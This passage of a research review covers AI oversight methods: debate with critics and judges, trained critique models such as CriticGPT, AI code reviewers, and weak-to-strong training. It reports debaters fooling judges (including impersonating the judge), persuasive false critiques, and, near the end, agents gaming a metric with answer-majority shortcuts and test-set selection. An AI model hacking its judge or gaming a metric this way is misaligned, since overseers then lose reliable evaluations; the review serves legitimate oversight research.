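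The MATH researchers instead blame the rules, under which the critic always speaks last and gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. They expect the same problem with other models and tasks. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation either, because the critic also spoke last in the main debates by Kenton and colleagues.

Several things differed at once:

| | Kenton and colleagues | MATH study |
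|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Similar to AIME, with room to improve | Levels 4 and 5 of MATH, largely saturated |
| Limit on the critic's text | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens, or several hundred words |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer where there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Debate training | Four runs | One seed for each format |

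The word limit seems the most likely single cause, since removing it produced the failure in the harder testbed. Repeating the MATH runs with a 100-word limit would test this directly. If the judge then stayed reliable, saturation would matter less than Kenton and colleagues think.

Unsaturated tasks with trustworthy answers are hard to find. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they surveyed were either saturated or noisily labelled. As models improve, they saturate more benchmarks, which leaves fewer crisp tasks on which debate can show a benefit.

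In training without a critic, accuracy rose and then collapsed in one study but kept rising in the other, so debate had no collapse to prevent in the second. A third study, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using verdicts from various model judges. In 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 3.7 percentage points. Under one judge, the approval rate for held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

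The wrong answers that fooled Wang's judges were mostly ordinary-looking solutions, without the impersonation that Kenton and colleagues saw. In one that a seven-billion-parameter judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

Wang's results also suggest that hacking depends not only on how far the judge lags behind the model it supervises. Nearly all of these judges were at least as large as the model in training, and the models still fooled them. How badly a judge was fooled correlated with how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner. Twelve pairings are too few to be conclusive, and the only judge smaller than its model came from a different model family. Still, describing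 a testbed as "a weaker judge and a stronger model" seems to leave out a lot.

### Choosing the best of many instead of training

Because training is expensive and unpredictable, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a substitute for it. Its 2026 experiment used 28 questions from programming, ARC puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. For each question, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. In some versions, it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model judged every combination.

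The researchers then imitated training by selecting the most successful outputs, a technique known as best-of-N. Choosing the best of n random draws from a pool of N solutions picks the solution with rank r, where N is the highest rank, with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected in one draw and an 18% chance in ten. The same method can select the most damaging critiques, so researchers can strengthen either side separately without training anything.

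Selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy on the programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on the ARC puzzles. Adding a critic generally helped. Adding rebuttals helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the Lean proofs.

Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference on average, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. It could help on individual programming problems, especially when a better critique included an input that made the program fail. One of these problems is to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that matched the sample answer. For a star with two arms, each one step long, the formula gives 6.

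A weak critique also got 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique got 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other. The strong critique was right to reject the formula, so it counted as a success even though its own arithmetic was also wrong.

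The main advantages of best-of-N are that it works on models whose weights outside researchers can't change, and that researchers can analyse one set of responses at many strengths of selection. It is not especially cheap. Building the full set of responses with Sonnet cost about $500 per question, while the MATH researchers estimated that 100 steps of debate training with their much smaller model would cost $250.

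Best-of-N selection also can't reproduce everything that training does. It only finds behaviour that already appears among the samples, and it treats each question separately, whereas training can gradually build up a trick that works everywhere, such as impersonating the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a proposer's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics did. They suggest that proposers may be able to exploit the same weaknesses in the judge on many problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that best-of-N can't be used to study this.

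Tests without any optimisation resemble training even less. The critics that Elasky and colleagues studied objected to very few right answers, and the critic in the Gemini study also conceded often at first. Testing that critic before training would have made it look fairly honest. It would also have missed the main benefit, protecting the judge, because a judge needs little protection before debaters are optimised against it. A testbed's results therefore depend on the amount of training pressure as well as on its questions and judge.

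Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than having no critic, while Arcadia Alignment found that an unoptimised critic produced nearly all the benefit. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained critics beat fixed ones on biographies and code. But those critics had to name a specific flaw, such as a false statement, and an external check determined whether it was real, so they couldn't win through forceful argument alone. This arrangement suits tasks where each objection can be checked on its own, but many objections to a research plan can't be checked that way.

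### When there is no final answer to check

The mathematics judge could work out the answer itself and compare it with the proposer's, which it couldn't do on most fuzzy tasks. Kenton and colleagues point out that judging by the final answer is harder in one respect, because finding a flaw doesn't show that the answer is wrong. But it also lets the judge weigh a persuasive critic's objections against its own calculation. In mathematics, the critic's quibbles about wording rarely led to a majority of verdicts in its favour. A debate about a research proposal would contain far more ambiguities to attack, and the judge couldn't calculate which ones mattered.

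Tuning the debate would also be harder on a fuzzy task. The team could see without known answers that an unrestricted critic was winning almost every debate, but they needed the answers to know that accuracy was collapsing. On a fuzzy task, a critic that wins 80% of its debates might be exposing bad work or misleading the judge, and developers would have to choose a word limit without knowing which.

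Kenton and colleagues also doubt how well their judge represents a human overseer. The judge was a smaller, related model with similar training to the one it judged, whereas people may fail in quite different ways when they supervise a system far more capable than themselves. The researchers add that their setup more closely resembles real oversight if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

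They propose to study fuzzy tasks by training with small models and then using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of known answers. This would show whether the proposer had only learned the weaknesses of one judge. It wouldn't catch errors that both judges make, and Wang's results suggest that there are some. Wrong solutions that had fooled two of the Qwen judges also raised a Llama judge's rate of wrong approvals, though by less. A higher score from the stronger judge could therefore reflect either better work or a weakness that both judges share.

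## Critique: arithmetic against summaries, planted errors against natural ones

Training a critic to win debates gives it an incentive to mislead the judge. Researchers can remove that incentive by instead training the critic on criticisms that people consider correct and useful. OpenAI teams did this in 2022 and 2024, and both ran an artificial test alongside a more natural one.

### Answering, recognising flaws and stating them

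Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether models can describe to people the flaws they detect. A model that can detect a bad answer but can't explain what is wrong with it is of little use to an overseer. They trained each model to answer questions, judge whether an answer has a flaw, and describe the flaw.

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, with people judging the results. For example, one summary placed a story about a King Steve in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the story takes place in a video game, Minecraft. There were also four tasks on which a program could check both answers and criticisms:

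- **Addition.** Add two six-digit numbers. A criticism names a wrong digit and gives the right one.
- **3-SAT.** Set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A criticism names a clause that fails.
- **Alphabetising.** Sort a list of words. A criticism names a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order.
- **RACE.** Answer multiple-choice questions about a passage. A criticism names a wrong answer and gives the right one.

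To put the three abilities on one scale, the researchers had the model write two answers to each question and compared ways of choosing between them. G is the quality of an average answer, with no choosing. D is the quality of the answer that the model itself rates as less likely to be flawed. For C, the model criticises both answers, a person or program decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are, and the answer with the less serious criticism wins. The gaps are:

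GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

Suppose a model gets 60% of additions right. A perfect chooser between two of its answers would fail only when both are wrong, so it would reach 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If choosing by the model's own ratings gives 75% and choosing by its criticisms gives 70%, the GD gap is 15 points, the GC gap is 10 and the CD gap is 5.

A positive CD gap suggests that the model detects flaws it doesn't describe. The gap can be negative because the checker discards false criticisms, so the model can benefit from guessing.

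### Whether the puzzles predicted the summaries

The GD and GC gaps were positive on every task, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The CD gap was less regular:

| Task | CD gap | Trend with larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Positive | Roughly constant |
| 3-SAT | Positive | Possibly shrinking |
| Addition | Negative | Possibly falling further |
| Alphabetising | Listed under neither sign | Possibly shrinking |
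| RACE | Negative | Rising |

Results on the four checkable tasks would have led to the correct prediction that criticisms help to pick out better summaries. But they would not have settled whether models recognise more flaws in summaries than they can state, because the logic puzzle results point to the right answer and the addition and RACE results point to the wrong one. RACE is probably the most similar of the four to summarising, since it also involves reading a passage, so relying on the most similar task would have led to the wrong prediction.

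The trends on checkable tasks would also have misled people about summaries. On most of the checkable tasks, larger models seemed to get better at stating flaws relative to recognising them, which suggests that the gap might close as models grow. Larger models showed no such improvement on summaries, and Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task.

The comparison is imperfect. For the checkable tasks, each size of model learned from criticisms of its own answers, while all sizes learned summarising from the same data. The summaries also could be checked only against human judgement, and people missed a lot. They found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's summaries without help, and in 78% when they were shown the model's criticisms.

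A positive gap may not mean the same thing on both kinds of task. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could guess from a summary's style which labeller would have written it, and rate it as poor because that labeller's summaries tend to be poor, without detecting any particular flaw, which can't happen with addition.

Labellers who saw the model's criticisms reported about 50% more flaws, but some of these may have been false criticisms they accepted. To check, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and note the flaw they had hidden. Other labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. This test with planted errors is the study's best evidence that critique helps people judge summaries.

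### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) also used planted errors for training. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that reviewed short pieces of code, mostly Python, written by ChatGPT. Contractors edited the code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew which bugs the critiques should mention. CriticGPT learned from these rankings through RLHF.

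One request in the paper was for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed this out. It also criticized the error messages and the fact that the code opened files only for reading, but overstated how much these mattered.

The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural ones, which an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's code. On planted bugs, CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more than experienced contractors did, and contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The results on planted bugs therefore correctly predicted that contractors would prefer CriticGPT's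 critiques on natural bugs, but overstated how often.

Some of this drop probably comes from how the team selected the natural bugs. A person had already caught each one, so it isn't surprising that other people did relatively well on them. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more serious on average.

In another experiment, the team looked for natural errors that people had missed. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again using the critique, and 24% of the time they said it had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The difference is encouraging, but a persuasive false criticism would also raise the 24% figure.

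The ranking of critics was less stable. A version of CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning, but without the later search for better critiques, clearly beat ChatGPT on planted bugs. Yet its critiques of natural bugs could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. It had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. ChatGPT had also been trained more, and the critic beat a similarly trained version of ChatGPT on natural bugs. Training on planted errors still helped, since critics trained without them did much worse on both kinds of bug.

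### Invented problems and nitpicks

CriticGPT invented fewer problems and raised fewer nitpicks (trivial complaints) than ChatGPT, but did both far more often than people. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT fell between CriticGPT alone and people alone. OpenAI said trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's on natural bugs partly because they contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems, but McAleese and colleagues call the remaining rate "still quite high".

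The models that invented the most problems also tended to catch the most real bugs. The search procedure let the researchers choose between short critiques with fewer false claims and long ones that missed fewer bugs, but they didn't know which would be better for training. A study that reports only how many bugs a critic catches therefore leaves out how many it invents.

An early critic also gave contractors no significant help on one set of natural errors with known answers. The contractors had 20 minutes to say which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem passed its tests. The critic couldn't spot the bugs, so it lacked the advantage over the judge that Elasky and colleagues later proposed as a condition for debate to work.

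### How planted errors differ from natural ones

The contractors' bugs were harder to spot than natural ones, but planted bugs can also be easier. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 42 hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each design had a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model made while trying to write it, and a version with a small automatic change, such as a swapped operator. The models missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews and the planted bug in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that the planted bugs were easier because a swapped operator is a single visible change, whereas a model's own mistake is part of code generated to look right.

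The two studies probably disagree because their bugs were made differently. The contractors were trying to get bugs past a critic, whereas the other study's bugs came from a program that swapped operators. Planted bugs can look natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), people with Python experience could tell model-generated bugs from real ones only 55% of the time. But they saw each bug next to its fix, so the result doesn't show that the generated bugs were as hard to find as real ones.

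Planting also changes how common errors are. Every altered program has at least one, whereas much real work has no serious errors, so false alarms matter far more in real work. On Mahmud's main set of 114 designs, the models together caught about 96% of the buggy versions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. If half of all designs are buggy, as in the test, 80% of the designs such a reviewer rejects have a bug. If one in 20 is buggy, only 17% do. Switching from natural bugs to planted ones does not reveal this problem, because false alarms occur on correct designs.

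People who plant errors may never think of some kinds that occur naturally. McAleese and colleagues note that complex real bugs can be spread over many lines and hard to locate or explain, but they did not study such bugs.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger difference. They scored five models by F1, which combines the share of a model's bug reports that are correct with the share of existing bugs it finds. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first on both planted bugs and real pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), but it scored 0.847 on the former and 0.066 on the latter. The model that came second on planted bugs came last on pull requests.

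This drop shouldn't be taken at face value, because the real changes were much longer than the planted ones, with a median of 117 lines against 5. The researchers also treated whatever lines a bug fix altered as the location of the bug, although fixes often include reformatting and unrelated tidying. On a separate set of 50 real pull requests, with comments that people had selected as correct, Haiku scored 0.364, so poor labels may explain a good part of the drop.

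Natural errors need careful checking for the same reason. Mahmud found six "buggy" designs that were equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of simulator quirks. Before they were removed, these designs made up half of the bugs the models had apparently missed.

### Long solutions with the errors marked

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried to combine realistic errors with reliable labels. They collected long solutions to difficult questions and had experts confirm which were correct and what was wrong with the others. One of the five datasets, CELS, covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban.

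Some of the errors are natural. The medical dataset contains GPT-4's mistakes on examination questions. Two clinicians reviewed them, spending a median of 29 minutes on each question. For CELS, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argue for both of two opposing answers, and at least two specialists checked every sentence. The other errors are planted. GPT-4 drafted the flawed science solutions, and experts, most of them with PhDs, rewrote the majority to make the mistakes subtler. GPT-4 also inserted bugs into working programs, and the team kept those that failed their tests but that GPT-4 judged correct.

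The table shows the best model's scores in the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*. F1 measures how well the model separates correct solutions from flawed ones. The last column shows the share of flawed solutions (or sentences, for CELS) in which the model named the right error.

| Dataset | Source of the errors | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Named the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4's own mistakes | 0.94 | 80% |
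| CELS: surgery | Arguments for both answers | 0.94 | 82% |
| CELS: law | Arguments for both answers | 0.90 | 82% |
| CELS: Lojban | Arguments for both answers | 0.90 | 87% |
| Advanced science | Planted, mostly revised by experts | 0.80 | 69% |
| Theorem-based problems | Planted by GPT-4, reviewed by the team | 0.87 | 87% |
| Programs | Planted by GPT-4 | 0.98 | Not scored |

Natural errors weren't consistently harder or easier to name than planted ones. But the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so this is weak evidence about the effect of planting errors.

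The results support the distinction between recognising a flaw and stating it. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. The hardest test used arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. The low human score suggests that the experts didn't always agree on what the fault was.

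The team also excluded from scoring the roughly 18% of CELS sentences on which reviewers disagreed. It set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician had chosen the official answer. These exclusions left the less fuzzy part of the material, as the clean-up of BigCodeBench did. Recchia and colleagues add that the errors may differ from those of a deceptive model or one trained to debate.

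### Critics in everyday use

By October 2025, OpenAI's Codex code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that CriticGPT influenced the Codex reviewer's design but wasn't itself suitable for deployment. CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code. A newer model caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when the team let it search the whole project and run the code.

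The team also accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They describe the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. The average comment then saves 10 minutes if half of the comments are correct, but wastes 6 minutes if only 30% are.

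Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. Figures for other systems are quite different. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) puts the share of resolved comments near 40% for Google's AutoCommenter, and *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites 73.8% for a system at the manufacturer Beko. The second paper also warns that closing a comment thread, or even applying a suggested edit, doesn't show that anyone fixed the fault.

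*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable figures. It covers the use of CodeRabbit, a popular review tool, in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to and rejected 56.3%. They dismissed as invalid (false, redundant or out of scope) more than a third of the comments about how the code functions. But developers replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments, so the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 3% to 94%, depending on what they thought of the rest.

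False alarms are a recurring problem in these reports, as the 2024 tests suggested they would be. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 pull requests and found that only about 40% of the extra issues ChatGPT raised were meaningful. CriticGPT's most impressive result, catching more planted bugs than people did, was a much weaker guide to how useful developers would find such a tool.

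Real use provides much less evidence about missed bugs. If neither the critic nor the developer notices a bug, it doesn't affect the acceptance rate. OpenAI measured how many known bugs its reviewer could find, but an earlier reviewer had reported those bugs and people had confirmed them, so the bugs that are hardest to find are probably missing. With less computation per review, the reviewer's performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on human code. Developers also acted on 46% of its comments on Codex's code, compared with 53% on human code. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but any weakness on AI-written code would matter most for oversight.

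Success with developers also doesn't show that a critic is suitable for training. Trębacz and colleagues treat the two uses as having opposite priorities, because in training, as in the MATH debates, false alarms matter less than missed mistakes. A critic that raises too many false alarms for developers might therefore still be useful for training, while one tuned to suit developers could miss too many errors.

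## Weak-to-strong training: from benchmark questions to a production model

A good critic reduces the mistakes in the overseer's labels. Weak-to-strong training instead trains a stronger model on the flawed labels and relies on it to learn the intended task anyway. Researchers have tried this on school science questions, chess, chat preferences and a commercial model, so there are several chances to check whether a result on one kind of task predicts the next.

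### Three tasks with three different patterns

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. In each experiment, a small model, the supervisor, labeled examples for a larger one, the student. For the language tasks, they turned 22 public datasets into yes/no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In the preference task, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

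With plain training on the supervisor's labels, the results were:

| Task | PGR | Effect of a larger student with the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls |
| Chat preferences | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

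The last column matters most for oversight, because the gap between people and AI systems may become much wider than any gap in these experiments. If we extrapolated from the language benchmarks, we would expect the method to work better as the gap grows, but from chess we would expect it to stop working.

Plain training did worst on chat preferences, the fuzziest of the three tasks. Fuzziness may not be the cause, because with the weakest supervisors plain training did no better on chess puzzles, which have clear correct answers. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and preference results as an open question.

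One possible explanation is that some kinds of knowledge are easier to elicit from the student than others. When the researchers first trained the student on the text of the chat replies, without showing which replies people had preferred, PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2. When they also stopped training at the best moment, it reached 0.3 to 0.4, comparable with the other tasks. They needed the correct labels to find that moment, so this isn't a usable method. But it suggests that much of the shortfall on preferences came from how they trained the student and not from the fuzziness of the task.

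### A technique that relied on balanced answers

The largest improvement on the language tasks came from rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

The student's training target became a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer, with up to 75% of the weight on its own answer. Burns and colleagues turned the student's probabilities into yes/no answers using a cutoff that made exactly half of each batch "yes". This was reasonable because they had balanced the datasets so that about half of the correct answers were "yes".

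Outputs from real work aren't evenly split between good and bad. If 80% of the outputs in a batch are good and the cutoff accepts only half of the batch, at least 30% of the batch will be good outputs that the student learns to reject. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the right share from the supervisor's predictions, but those may be wrong too. Balancing made little difference on most datasets and a significant difference on a few, so it accounts for only part of the improvement. Still, it shows how a method can rely on a fact about the testbed that an overseer of real work would have to guess.

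The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that weren't already saturated, but none of the extra techniques reliably increased the gain. Rewarding confidence helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, but its average effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Burns and colleagues had also found that rewarding confidence helped little when the gap between the models was small, so the two results are consistent.

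*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye et al., 2025) tested more practical tasks and again found that students outperformed their supervisors. So the prediction that a strong student will beat its weak supervisor has held up well across tasks, but predictions about how much it will gain and which technique will help most have not.

EleutherAI concluded that developers would need a kind of validation set to check that a model has generalised as intended. This check needs a more reliable signal than ordinary human supervision, and developers lack such a signal on tasks that are hard to supervise.

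### When the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiments and the problem of supervising superhuman systems. The first is that small models make different mistakes from people, and human mistakes may be much easier for a strong model to imitate.

In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although the researchers trained all of them to match its labels. This is encouraging only if larger students would also copy fewer mistakes from human supervisors, whose mistakes future models will probably have learned well from human writing.

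Suppose a supervisor gets 30% of its labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, the student can't tell from a question whether its label is wrong, so its best guess about any label is the true answer. With enough examples, it could become almost perfectly accurate. But suppose the supervisor instead always gets the longest 30% of the questions wrong. The student can then match every label by learning the task and reversing its answers on long questions, which leaves it only 70% accurate.

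Burns and colleagues tested this by planting different patterns of mistakes at the same error rate. They reversed labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, or on the questions where a well-trained strong model was most confidently correct. Students' results varied widely between these versions. Students learned mistakes on the longest questions much faster than they learned a small model's ordinary mistakes.

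In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to each question, which made the verdict trivial to copy. With plain training, average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the reward for confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the reward still helped on several tasks.

Nobody would deliberately put the overseer's verdict into the question like this, but a model that can predict the verdict has almost the same information. For example, a model trained on every physics paper published before 1880 could accurately predict how a panel of physicists of that time would grade a paper that assumed the aether.

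Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express the same problem as a bound:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √(disagreement)

Disagreement measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's, and C is a positive constant. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has zero disagreement and makes just as many errors. Ordinary training reduces disagreement, so if it succeeds completely, the student can't improve on its supervisor. But disagreement helps only where the supervisor is wrong, and a matching upper bound allows the student's error to rise by the same amount.

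It's unclear whether people would be worse supervisors than small models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85 across pairs of models). Part of the gain came from things the supervisor knew and the student didn't. People probably know many things that models don't, which should help. But models have read a lot about how people think, which should make human mistakes easier for them to learn.

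The mistakes in real supervision are also unlikely to be random. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) describes the errors that models and hurried people make on complex writing tasks as mostly systematic, and attributes them to faulty reasoning and social biases. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), such errors do even more damage when the new examples differ from those the supervisor learned from, because the supervisor can then be confidently wrong. An experiment that added random noise to correct labels would leave out these systematic errors and make weak-to-strong training look much easier than it is.

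### Answers the student may already have read

The second difference is that the student's pretraining data already contain human-level answers. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that their models were pretrained on science questions similar to those in one of the language datasets. On such a task, the supervisor's labels only have to elicit knowledge that people have already written down. A superhuman system's most important knowledge might not appear in any text, and weak labels might not be enough to elicit it.

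The chess results show how much ability a model can gain from pretraining. The pretraining data included many chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher, well above beginner level. Some student models trained on a much weaker model's moves did worse on the puzzles than they did without that training. In those cases, the weaker model's labels seem to have masked ability the student already had.

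To reduce this problem, Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with image models. The student had learned from pictures alone, without seeing any labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. PGR is therefore

(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 0.42

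So a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen human answers to the task. This result is useful, but the differences between, for example, a cat and a dog are visible in the pictures. The experiment provides little evidence about knowledge that a model has worked out for itself and that people lack.

### Nine AI agents look for better methods

None of the techniques that Burns and colleagues tried worked consistently on every task, and many did no better than plain training. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used AI agents to search for better techniques. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed ideas, wrote code, trained models and shared findings on a forum. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

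The three tasks, each with two possible answers, were choosing the better of two chat replies, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, and judging whether a program is right. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of computing.

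The comparison with the two researchers isn't entirely fair. They were tuning existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their scores on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably somewhat inflated, although this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference from 0.23.

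Many of the agents' methods were fairly simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples whose labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them, and reached 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by favouring examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, measuring similarity with the student's internal representations. A more complicated method reached 0.93, partly by rewarding the student for giving the same verdict whichever order the two replies appeared in.

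### How one method corrects the labels

EM Posterior, a method the team later tried on a production model, treats the supervisor's label as evidence about the true answer and combines it with the strong model's own prediction.

Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A, and the method estimates that the supervisor is right 70% of the time on examples like this one. Before any training, the strong model gives reply B a 90% chance of being better. The probability that A is better is then

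(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 21%

The corrected label favours B. The method trains the student on these corrected labels, uses the student's improved predictions to re-estimate where the supervisor is wrong, and repeats the process once.

Now suppose the strong model is barely leaning towards B, at 52%. The probability that A is better is

(0.48 × 0.7) / (0.48 × 0.7 + 0.52 × 0.3) = 68%

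The label still favours A, so the method has corrected nothing. The strong model must be more than 70% confident in the other reply to overrule this supervisor. The method therefore works only if the strong model's own predictions are confident and usually right.

### From chat replies to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues took two of the ideas that the agents had found on chat preferences and tried them on mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method, which had scored 0.97 on chat preferences, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved.

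The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own answers before training, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. Developers can check this accuracy before they move a method to a new task. This explanation has little to do with fuzziness. Whether a program is right has a clearer answer than which chat reply is better, but the best method did worse on the programs.

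The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preferences about helpfulness. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was EM Posterior, which had scored 0.78 on the original chat task. The best configuration raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

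Wen and colleagues suspect that the problem was their failure to bring out what the model knew, and that the method has no fundamental limit at this scale. They had asked the model to choose between reply A and reply B with a single token, and its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They hadn't tried letting it reason before choosing, or scoring the replies in more detail.

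This is plausible, since EM Posterior can't do much when the strong model is only 52% sure. Another possibility is that many of the production comparisons were between replies of about equal quality. In those cases the model may be right to be almost undecided, and asking it to reason for longer could make it more confident without making it more accurate. Comparing the strength of the model's preferences with how often people agreed about each pair would help separate these explanations.

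The trial also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it's unclear which change mattered. The gain of 0.5 points isn't a PGR, so it can't be compared directly with 0.78. A high score on small models was not enough to make this method useful in production on the first attempt. The trial provides no evidence about the method that scored 0.97, because the team didn't try that one on Sonnet.

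Wen and colleagues also warn that ideas involving reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt, which mostly failed on their small models, might work on more capable ones. Researchers who test only on small models may therefore discard methods that would have worked on the more capable models that needed them.

### Shortcuts to the label

The team had used chat preferences for the main search because the agents kept finding ways to solve the other two tasks without learning from the supervisor.

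In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. If five of the dataset's eight solutions to a problem end in 42 and the others in 40, 41 and 48, an agent can mark the five as right and the other three as wrong without reading the reasoning. An agent can apply this rule without using the supervisor's labels or the student's mathematical ability, and still get a high PGR.

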